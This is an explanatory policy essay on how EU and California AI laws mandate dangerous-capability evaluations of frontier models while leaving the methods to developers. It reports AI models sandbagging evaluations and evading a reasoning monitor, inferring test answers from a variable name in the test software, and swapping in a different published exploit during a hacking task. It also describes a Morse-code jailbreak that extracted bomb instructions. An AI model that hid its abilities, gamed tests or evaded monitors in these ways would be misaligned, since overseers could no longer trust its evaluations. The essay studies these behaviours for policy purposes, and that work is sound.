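# When AI laws require evaluations without saying what they must contain

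## What a model evaluation is and where judgement enters

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, evaluate them before release to judge whether they could help cause serious harm, for instance by guiding someone through making a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer networks. Some evaluations are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Others are adversarial tests, also called red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave or reveal a dangerous ability.

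Companies began evaluating their models voluntarily. Since 2023 several have published safety frameworks, which set out how they test for severe risks and what they will do about the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will add safeguards or hold the model back. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "if-then commitments" for such promises. For example, if the model can meaningfully help novices build weapons of mass destruction, then the developer tightens security, access and monitoring. Developers describe their tests and the results in a system card, a report published with the model.

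Laws in the European Union and California now make parts of this routine compulsory. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares US state bills with international rules and finds safety frameworks among the four recurring measures. Laws usually pick out the models they cover by the computing power used to train them. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* describes as a proxy for capability. Bengio and colleagues point out that this proxy may be weakening, because developers can now also make a trained model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

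These AI laws leave most of the evaluation method to the developer. Critics expect this to produce paperwork, while defenders expect it to produce better testing than a rulebook would. Both want assurance, meaning that someone other than the developer has justified confidence that a safety claim is true. How much assurance an evaluation can give depends on how much of it rests on the developer's judgement. The developer uses judgement in designing the test, deciding how much effort to put into drawing out the model's ability, and interpreting the score.

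### Test design

Suppose a developer has nearly finished training a model and wants to know whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps: work out how the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for that harm, try to get the model to do them, and act if it succeeds.

"Biological weapon" is too vague to test, so the developer first has to decide whom it is worried about and what currently stops that person. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and the Critical threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or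 carry out the whole process without a human. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) hypothesises that novices chiefly lack laboratory skill, especially in working out why an experiment has failed. The rest of the test is based on that hypothesis. If novices are mainly stopped by the difficulty of getting materials, a high score on laboratory questions is weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

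Developers use stand-in tasks, either their own or borrowed, because a direct test would involve making a weapon. For the High level, OpenAI used four sets of questions. The largest has 322 virology problems from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk. Each problem presents a laboratory scenario and four to ten statements about it, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Barnett and Thiergart say that such tasks can support a claim of safety only if success at them is necessary for success at the real task. If someone could make the weapon without solving these laboratory problems, a model that fails them may still be dangerous.

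Evaluators must also choose what to measure. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for measuring dangerous abilities, separates three quantities that testers often treat as measures of danger. Knowledge alone overstates the risk, because a model may have hazardous information but refuse to share it. The refusal rate understates the risk, because a model may refuse nearly every request but give usable instructions in its few answers. Severity of harm covers only the answers the model gives. Reporting just one of the three therefore affects the conclusion about risk.

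### Elicitation

Next the developer picks a version of the model to evaluate. Training produces many snapshots, and the one released to the public normally has two kinds of safeguards: training that teaches the model to refuse, and separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released with two levels of safeguards, and describes a "helpful-only" version with none.

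The choice of which safeguards to leave on can greatly change the result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for one underlying model in several configurations, on a task about evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. With full production safeguards, the model refused every request. With the screening programs off, an early version refused 2.1% of them, and a version without the screening or the other safeguards refused none. After SecureBio flagged the 2.1%, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused everything even with the screening off. Testing with safeguards on measures how well the product is protected, while testing with them off measures what the model would do without them. Both results are useful, but it is misleading for a developer to report one as the other.

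Removing the safeguards does not settle the matter either. Anthropic's testers mostly used a helpful-only snapshot that predated the released model. Anthropic found that this snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small share of dangerous biology tasks, though the company does not think this changed its conclusions.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains that evidence that a model cannot do something counts only if the model was performing at its best. Each step costs money and staff time, and there is no natural place to stop. In one hacking test in the OpenAI card, for example, the model gets five attempts at each software flaw and earns full credit if any of them ends in complete control of the program. That rule is right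 if the worry is an attacker who needs to succeed only once. A developer that allowed a single attempt would be running a weaker test under the same name, and choices like this can change a score substantially.

In *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI said it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound". A few weeks later, in the GPT-6 Astra card, it called its capability evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities", since more prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more. The two statements are compatible because maximum effort gives the highest score among the settings OpenAI tried, and the model's real ability may be higher than that score.

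### Interpretation

Our imagined developer must now turn a set of answers, some of them refusals, into a score. One of OpenAI's four question sets contains 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and the company's threshold for concern is 80%. GPT-6 Astra got 38 right and 6 wrong, and declined to answer the other 16 fully. Its score was 63.33%, well below the threshold, but rose to 90% when OpenAI counted the refusals as successes. SecureBio leaves refusals out of the calculation, which would give about 86% here. OpenAI published both of its scores and relied on the higher one. A developer that published only the lower score would have misled readers, even though the number was accurate.

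Deciding what score counts as reaching a capability threshold also takes judgement, because safety frameworks describe the thresholds in words. On the SecureBio virology problems, OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would get, while Anthropic uses 22.1%, the experts' average. The difference has no effect today because both companies' models score above 55%, but a model at 25% would have raised a flag at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. The marks for OpenAI's Critical level have even less support. OpenAI writes that setting a mark "is difficult" for three of its four tests at that level, and for those three it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

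Human graders do not remove the problem. Anthropic asked specialists to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a weapons scenario. Two of the chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert. A third gave it 0, the score for a model that offers nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search.

After that, the developer decides. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra above the mark on three of the four High tests and treated the model as High as a precaution. The model reached the mark on none of the four Critical tests, so OpenAI did not treat it as Critical. Anthropic's reasoning about its lower biological threshold was looser. It wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes, and applied the safeguards because Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models it had already treated as passing. Anthropic concluded that the model falls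 short of the higher threshold, for novel weapons, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. That conclusion may well be correct, but it depends on human judgement and does not follow automatically from a score.

The last step is the system card. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, as is normal, so outsiders see only the card for much of this process.

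### Why a failed test proves so little

When a model succeeds at a task, such as breaking into a test system, that proves it can do the task, whatever prompts were used. But it may have succeeded in a way the test did not intend. In one hacking task, GPT-6 Astra could not exploit the flaw OpenAI had given it, so it recalled a different, already published flaw and used that. OpenAI warned that the model's perfect score on the whole test may be inflated for this sort of reason. Whether the task represents the danger being tested for depends on how the test was designed.

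A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or it may have refused or had a poor prompt, too few attempts or the wrong tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a model that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after its release. It concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability.

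The model may also hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) contains a formal argument that a model can reproduce exactly the behaviour of one that lacks the ability, so testing behaviour alone gives no upper limit on its ability unless the model cooperates. OpenAI tested sandbagging in practice by instructing GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of them for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model did this on instruction, but OpenAI still concluded that if the model sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

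Barnett and Thiergart want development halted where developers cannot justify their assumptions, but they accept that testers may be able to use a model's failures to rule out misuse by outsiders. The testers would need far more access than any outsider has. They would work with a version without safety training and be free to train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. If the model still fails, an ordinary criminal will probably fail with it. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable argument for a model that acts on its own, because nobody knows what it can do at its best.

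Weak testing looks like good news because developers want a low score on these evaluations, unlike candidates in most exams. A developer that tries ten prompts instead of a thousand saves money, gets a lower score and writes "below threshold" in its system card, in the same words a thorough developer would use.

How much a reader can learn from a clean test result depends on how likely the test was to reveal the dangerous ability. Let p be the chance, before testing, that the model has the ability, and d the chance that the test would reveal it if so. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model has the ability despite a clean result is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). When p is 20%, a clean result from a test that would catch the ability nine times in ten lowers that chance to about 2%. A clean result from a test that would catch it one time in ten lowers it only to about 18%.

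### Compliance theater

When d is zero, a clean result is certain from the start. This is the core of compliance theater, which is activity that satisfies a legal duty on paper without showing whether the risk is under control. A usable test is whether the activity would have had a different result if the model had been dangerous.

A developer could put the same 60 troubleshooting questions to the public version of its model, with every safeguard on. If the model refuses nearly all of them and the developer scores refusals as wrong answers, the system card will show a result far below the threshold for dangerous ability. A model that knew every answer but refused to give them would get the same result. The developer would still have formally met its duty to evaluate, and every sentence it published would be true.

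Evaluation theater differs from fraud, which requires a falsehood. A developer commits fraud if it measures 90% and reports 63%, or conceals a test that went badly. Theater is harder to punish because it can be entirely truthful, and the people who produce it may believe in it.

Honest but weak science also differs from theater, though less clearly. A weak test could have come out the other way, but not reliably enough, and its authors usually look for its faults and publish them. OpenAI is retiring a test of protein-binding prediction partly because some interim versions of the model had worked out from a variable name in the test software that each puzzle had exactly one right answer, which they were not supposed to know. Anthropic plans to drop a DNA-screening test because it doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work in a living cell. Nobody measures d directly, so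 outsiders have to judge it from signs like these, and from whether the tester removed the model's refusals, supplied tools and tried more than once.

An evaluation can be useless without being theater. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points to the case where the result is accurate but other priorities override it. An evaluation can also be of little use when a developer already treats its models as dangerous. OpenAI believes that two of its four High tests may be saturated, meaning that scores are now so high that they no longer separate one model from the next. Running those tests again would reveal little, but it would also do little harm, since the safeguards are on whatever the score.

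## What the laws require and what they leave to the developer

A law that requires developers to evaluate their models can specify or leave open the risks to test for, the tests, the effort put into elicitation, the score that counts as dangerous, the report, and who judges the result. The rules that matter most to the leading American developers come from the EU and California. The EU's AI Act states the duty to evaluate in brief, and a long, voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, relies mainly on what companies publish about themselves.

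| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to test for | "Systemic risks" in general | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | Four named risks |
| Tests | Adversarial testing and "standardised protocols" | Developer's choice, with some open-ended testing | Developer's choice |
| Elicitation | No rule | At least "state of the art", and a match for the relevant attackers | No rule |
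| Pass mark | None | Developer sets measurable tiers and a safety margin | Developer sets thresholds |
| Reporting | Documentation of adversarial testing | Detailed report to the EU's AI Office, short public summary where necessary | Public framework, public summary of results at release |
| Who judges | The developer, subject to the Commission | The developer, with outside evaluators in many cases, subject to the AI Office | The developer; the state can seek a fine if it breaks its own framework |

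### The European duty and the missing standard

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means risk that arises from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely across the European market. Providers, the companies that put such models on the market, must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The article doesn't specify any further what an evaluation must contain. Its other provisions cover mitigating those risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity.

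The duty took effect in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing it a year later, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes Article 55 as a legal obligation without a stable technical meaning, which leaves companies to supply the definition. The wording is also awkward because it requires protocols that are both standardised and state of the art. A protocol becomes standardised once enough people agree on it, and in a field that changes every few months the newest methods are seldom the agreed ones. A provider that picks an established test may find it saturated, as OpenAI suspects of two of its biology tests, but it cannot easily call a brand-new test standardised.

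The EU has an official procedure for giving such phrases a technical meaning. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to draft a "harmonised standard", checks the result against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", which, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, puts the burden on the authorities to prove that the company broke the law.

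No harmonised standard for general-purpose models existed on 30 July 2026, the cutoff date for the survey of AI rules in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), and none appears to be close. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. These concern "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment, which the Act regulates separately, so they will not give Article 55 a standard of its own. That work has also run late. In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

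Until a harmonised standard appears, Article 55 lets providers rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, and Schwab and colleagues read the Act the same way. Some commentators credit the Code with more legal force than it has. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the presumption as a strong reason to sign. Schwab and colleagues add that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. The Code does not bind anyone who has not signed it. A signatory that follows it has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still disagree.

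### What the Code asks of an evaluation

The Commission appointed independent experts, who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the text and a statement from the drafting chairs, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories.

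Signatories must assess four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

They must also consider a wider list of harms, from major accidents to damage to democratic processes, and assess any that their model could cause on a systemic scale. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm might happen. The number of scenarios and the level of detail need only be "appropriate".

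Signatories can choose almost all of their tests themselves. The chapter gives examples, such as question sets, red teaming and "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. None of the listed methods is compulsory, but signatories must include some open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for abilities and behaviour that nobody predicted.

An appendix then sets quality standards for whatever tests the company has picked. Evaluations need internal validity, meaning results as accurate as the test setting allows, and external validity, meaning results that are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. They must also be reproducible. The glossary only gives examples of what may count as proof of each, so a company can choose among them. For internal validity, these include large samples, repeated runs with stronger and weaker prompts,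 close reading of transcripts and keeping test questions out of the training data.

The appendix has stricter requirements for elicitation. Evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that they fail to draw out what the model can do, or that the model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging. The techniques it mentions include more computing time, better tools, prompt engineering and further training. At a minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the relevant scenario and test the model with tools and software equivalent to those its users are likely to have.

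The rule linking effort to attackers is the most useful in the appendix, because it gives evaluators a reason to stop at a particular level of effort. If the scenario is a lone novice with a subscription, competent prompting might be enough. If it is a well-funded group that has stolen the model, the evaluators probably have to retrain the model. But the company writes the scenario, so it has some influence over how much effort the rule requires.

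These rules would bar a signatory from using the sham test described earlier, which counts a safeguarded model's refusals as wrong answers. Evaluators must try to get around the refusals because a real attacker would. The appendix also entitles evaluation teams to engineering support for finding refusals that artificially lower a score and, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

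The teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, which they can show through a doctorate or equivalent experience, a published and widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. They also need enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough time. The appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate in most cases.

Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators and give them adequate access, information and time. They are exempt if they search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and fail to appoint anyone suitable, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. They are also exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To meet that test, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from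 minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A model released before the Code can serve as the reference if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A developer's most capable model yet should rarely qualify, so this second exemption will mostly help with smaller and cheaper models.

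### What the AI Office receives

The company sends the results to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, in a document called a Model Report. The report is due by the time the model reaches the market, but the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explain how the company ran and scored each test and how it elicited the model's capabilities.

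It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is very few for a test with 322 questions, such as SecureBio's virology set, but it can still be enough to expose a misleading score. For example, GPT-6 Astra declined to fully answer 16 of OpenAI's 60 troubleshooting questions. Five random samples would have included at least one of those 16 about 80% of the time. An official who noticed one could ask for more samples, and the signatory would have to supply them.

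Signatories publish only summaries of their reports, "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Under the Code, a company may release a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable, and the company decides what counts as acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it defines measurable tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The company adds a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail.

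None of these requirements sets a specific number. On the virology questions, OpenAI's mark of 31% and Anthropic's of 22.1% are both measurable, and nothing in the chapter favours either. A company has to justify its tiers and margin to the AI Office, which can object but would have to argue from general principles.

The phrase "state of the art" sets the minimum for evaluation, elicitation, risk modelling and much else. The glossary defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice", and defines best practice as what the providers of these models accept as the best methods. The standard therefore changes over time, and the regulated companies have a large influence on it, though academics and government testers can also advance the forefront. To challenge a company's elicitation, the AI Office would have to establish where the forefront was at the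 time, and some of the relevant knowledge is held inside the companies. Signatories must at least keep a record of why they relied on a particular method and show it on request.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, contained no numerical targets (key performance indicators) and said not to expect any in the final version. Instead, it made the reporting commitments more precise. The finished chapter follows the same approach. Its firmest numbers concern time and paperwork, such as the 20 business days, the five samples, and an updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models if they have changed.

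### Companies that have not signed

A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has the same duty under Article 55 and must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting it. In its guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's own measures with those in the Code. It adds that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply.

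This makes the Code the reference point even for a company that rejected it. Still, a company can use a gap analysis to defend a gap, for example by arguing that lighter elicitation is adequate for its models or that its own staff can do what the Code expects of outside evaluators. Article 55 has too little detail to settle such an argument, so the Commission would have to decide each case on its merits.

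### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must manage risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, autonomous cyberattacks, AI systems that on their own commit serious crimes such as murder or extortion, and AI systems that evade their developers' or users' control. These risks overlap with those in the EU's Code, which also includes harmful manipulation.

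Under SB 53, a large developer's central duty is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a "frontier AI framework", the law's term for a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches a list of topics, including assessing catastrophic risk, working with third parties and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It must also explain the developer's capability thresholds, which the developer sets itself. So the law requires a developer to have and describe an approach to testing, but sets no standard for how good the approach must be. Kodama and Chen compare the European and Californian rules topic by topic, and under "model evaluation standards" they list an entry for the Code but none for SB 53.

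The framework is legally binding because the law requires the developer to comply with it. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large tier. The same cap applies to failing to publish a required document or failing to report an incident.

The more precisely a developer has written its framework, the more this constrains it. A company that promises 1,000 attempts at every hacking task and makes 500 has broken its framework. If another company promises "appropriate elicitation" and makes ten attempts, it has tested far less, but a court would find it much harder to say that it broke its framework.

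A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These summaries can omit sample outputs and how the developer elicited the model's capabilities. Readers of a California report therefore learn less about the tests than the AI Office does from a Model Report, but California's reports are public, while European officials must keep what they receive confidential.

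SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This is probably the law's most useful provision against sham tests. A developer that announced a score "far below our threshold", knowing that the score consisted of refusals, would be using a true number to mislead. Proving this would take evidence of what the company knew, some of which could come from staff. The law protects employees in risk roles who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, and Kodama and Chen note that California employees more generally can report a breach of a published safety policy. A developer that sincerely believed the same test was adequate would have a much better defence.

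Large developers must also give California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, except in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The exception is sensible because without it, developers could avoid reporting by not running such tests.

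New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as very similar to SB 53, with two main differences. Developers must write more detailed frameworks than California requires, and they must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. The extra detail should give the state more promises to hold a company to, though the developer still writes those promises itself, as in California.

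At the federal level, El Filali and Bedar point to the voluntary risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools, but NIST avoided prescribing how much evaluation is sufficient.

### Evaluation rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues looked for similar duties in places that have no frontier developer of their own. They covered the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, India and Kenya. They excluded the United States and China, so SB 53 and RAISE are not in the totals. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched statute books, official gazettes and regulators' websites, using the same terms for every jurisdiction. They worked from the full official texts, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

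A provision counted as an evaluation rule only if it made clear what an identifiable actor had to measure or check. A duty to hold an annual audit, with no further detail, would not count. The researchers also recorded when they found no rule in a jurisdiction, to distinguish it from jurisdictions that nobody had searched.

The researchers found 136 evaluation provisions in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only six of them, about 4%, are binding law, compared with 22% of provisions across all four subjects in the study, which also covered risk assessment, prohibitions and incident reporting. Two of the six don't require anyone to carry out a particular evaluation. Of the remaining four, one governs court AI in Brazil, and another covers checks that the European AI Office itself carries out on systems built on general-purpose models. The researchers describe only the other two, Article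 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act, as applying to the company that built the model.

The Korean entry is doubtful. The paper's findings section conflicts with its abstract, which concludes that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The wording of Article 30 supports the abstract. The article deals mainly with state support for verification and certification, and it requires companies only to make an effort to obtain certification before they offer "high-impact" AI, a category that depends on how people use the system. This is a weak obligation even by the standards of Article 55. The paper relied on AI-assisted translation for Korean, which may help explain the discrepancy.

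South Korea does have other binding duties. Schwab and colleagues report that its Framework Act and the 2026 decree implementing it require "AI business operators", meaning both developers and companies that deploy AI, to assess and manage risk. Korea and the EU are also the only places in the sample where a model's capability can bring it within the law's scope. But the Act refers to broader concerns, including critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, and names no catastrophic risk such as weapons or loss of control. A Korean developer therefore has even more freedom than a signatory of the Code to decide which dangerous abilities to look for.

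Of the 136 provisions in the sample, 90, or about two thirds, provide for self-assessment, and 30 allow an independent third party to do the assessment. Some allow either and are counted in both totals. Because 43 of the provisions apply to companies and agencies that deploy AI and 40 to providers, the totals do not show how often model developers in particular assess themselves. Third parties usually become involved at the certification stage, and often under older rules for banks or data protection.

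Pass marks are as scarce here as in the EU and California. Safety testing is the most common method, with 21 provisions, but the great majority of provisions name a method without giving a benchmark, a threshold or a definition of failure. Uplift studies, the most direct way to test whether a model helps an attacker, appear only in the EU Code and the published approach of the UK's AI Security Institute.

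The percentages call for some caution because the researchers generally made one record for each section of a document, so a long guideline can count for more than a statute. Of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions, 13 come from New South Wales. The 4% figure therefore partly reflects how much guidance governments write. Guidance may also have more effect than its legal status suggests, since a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The paper is a working draft and has at least one more inconsistency. A summary table lists evaluation rules for Taiwan, but the text reports none. The small number of binding duties on developers is a more reliable result than any of the ratios because a reader can check each duty against the law.

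More such duties may come from Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya, which have all drafted bills that would bind providers. None had passed by the end of July 2026, and two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form. Governments have moved faster to build their own capacity to test AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and evaluates only the leading models that companies choose to submit. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions now have an official body that evaluates AI, but the European AI Office is the only one with the power to act on its findings.

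## The case for leaving the methods open

The main defenders of open-ended duties think that legislators who write testing methods into law will probably choose badly, and that governments would do better to check the methods developers choose. They call this "trust but verify", and California has gone furthest in adopting it.

The doctrine came out of a failed bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, submit to yearly outside audits and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a Berkeley dean, a Stanford computer scientist and the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, for advice on what to do instead. Their team's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), proposed that companies publish information about their systems, that policy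 draw on industry's expertise, and that independent parties check safety claims. It took no position on any particular bill, but SB 53 followed within months.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, applies the doctrine to that law. Under this approach, the state "trusts frontier AI companies, which hold much of the relevant technical expertise," to design their own risk management and disclose the supporting evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute (AEI) study of the California, New York and Illinois laws, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for "a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track".

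Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, had already made the argument in more detail. They distinguish principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", from rules, such as a duty to follow a named evaluation protocol. Lawmakers can choose a different point between the two for each duty. Schuett and colleagues would write a specific rule only where people understand the risk well and know what behaviour reduces it. They think evaluation does not yet meet either condition. The most abstract duty they describe would require companies to test their systems with "adequate methods". A slightly more specific one would name evaluations and red teaming, list the types of ability to look for, and require outside testers. Article 55 of the EU AI Act falls somewhere between those two.

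Two contributors have since joined companies that these laws regulate. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report while at the Foundation for American Innovation, now works at OpenAI. Carnegie discloses both moves and says the two men worked on the report before changing jobs. Their new employers would still benefit from looser rules, so the arguments have to be convincing without relying on the contributors' reputations.

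### Written methods go stale

Evaluators change their methods every few months, while a legislature can take years to amend a statute. If a law names a method, companies will have to keep using it after better ones exist, and may have no legal reason to use the better ones. The law should therefore state the purpose of testing but not the method.

Schuett and colleagues called the science of evaluation "currently more art than science". They worried most about elicitation, because the best way to draw out a model's abilities can differ considerably from one model to the next. A protocol that suits one model could understate another's abilities. They would keep even voluntary standards abstract, partly because standards bodies that need many members to agree can be slow. Europe's overdue standards for high-risk AI suggest that this concern was justified.

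Critics made a similar complaint about SB 1047, which used a fixed threshold to determine which models it covered. They warned that the threshold could eventually cover routine development while missing smaller models that had reached dangerous abilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That dispute was about which models to test, but an outdated testing method could also waste effort on harmless models and pass dangerous ones.

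These arguments are stronger against naming methods in a statute than against letting an agency set methods and revise them every year. Some requirements also go out of date slowly. A rule that evaluators must test a version of the model that does not refuse requests, or must have at least 20 working days for testing, would have made sense in 2024 and still does.

Schuett and colleagues accept much of this. They expect regulation to become more rule-based as good practice emerges, and they think lawmakers can already be specific about some duties, such as what a developer must report. Individual tests do become less useful over time, as OpenAI suspects two of its biology tests have. This is a strong argument against putting a test or a score into law, but a much weaker one against requiring a minimum of effort.

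### A fixed test invites training for it

Suppose a law made SecureBio's 322 virology problems the official test and required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 22.1%. A developer could avoid the safeguards by keeping dangerous virology out of the training data, which would make the model safer. It could also get the same official result by training the model to get this kind of question wrong while leaving most of its other knowledge intact.

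Training a model for the test makes the test less likely to reveal a dangerous ability without making the model less likely to have one, so a clean result is much weaker evidence of safety. The usual warning from another industry is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that recognised the official emissions test.

But an open-ended duty does not remove the temptation. A developer that chooses its own test knows it at least as well as it would know a statutory one, and can choose a test that its model is likely to fail. Lawmakers could also fix the procedure and keep the questions secret, as school examiners do. Schuett and colleagues write that developers' conflict of interest might favour principles, because companies will try to "game the rules", or rules, because nobody can trust companies to interpret principles for themselves.

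The best reply is that a duty to test adequately lets the regulator object that a test was bad and ask for more, whereas under a fixed rule a company that passes the official test has complied, whatever it did to pass. The European AI Office could raise that objection, but California could not easily do so, because SB 53 sets no standard for how good a developer's approach must be. Secret tests would be a more direct answer to companies gaming the official test, but a government can use them only if it has people who can write and run them well.

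### Developers know more than legislators

Good elicitation takes detailed knowledge of a particular model, and most of that knowledge is inside the company that built it. Schuett and colleagues point out that developers have many of the best technical staff, can pay them more than other research institutions can, and know from experience which techniques work on their own models. Developers have also invented safety methods that others now use, such as OpenAI's way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Officials writing the protocol without this knowledge would probably get it wrong, so the developer should design the tests.

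That conclusion also assumes that officials can judge work they could not have designed. Schuett and colleagues think judging it is "significantly easier" than designing it. A regulator who does not know how many attempts a model should get at each hacking task can still see that one company allowed ten and another a thousand, and can ask the first company why.

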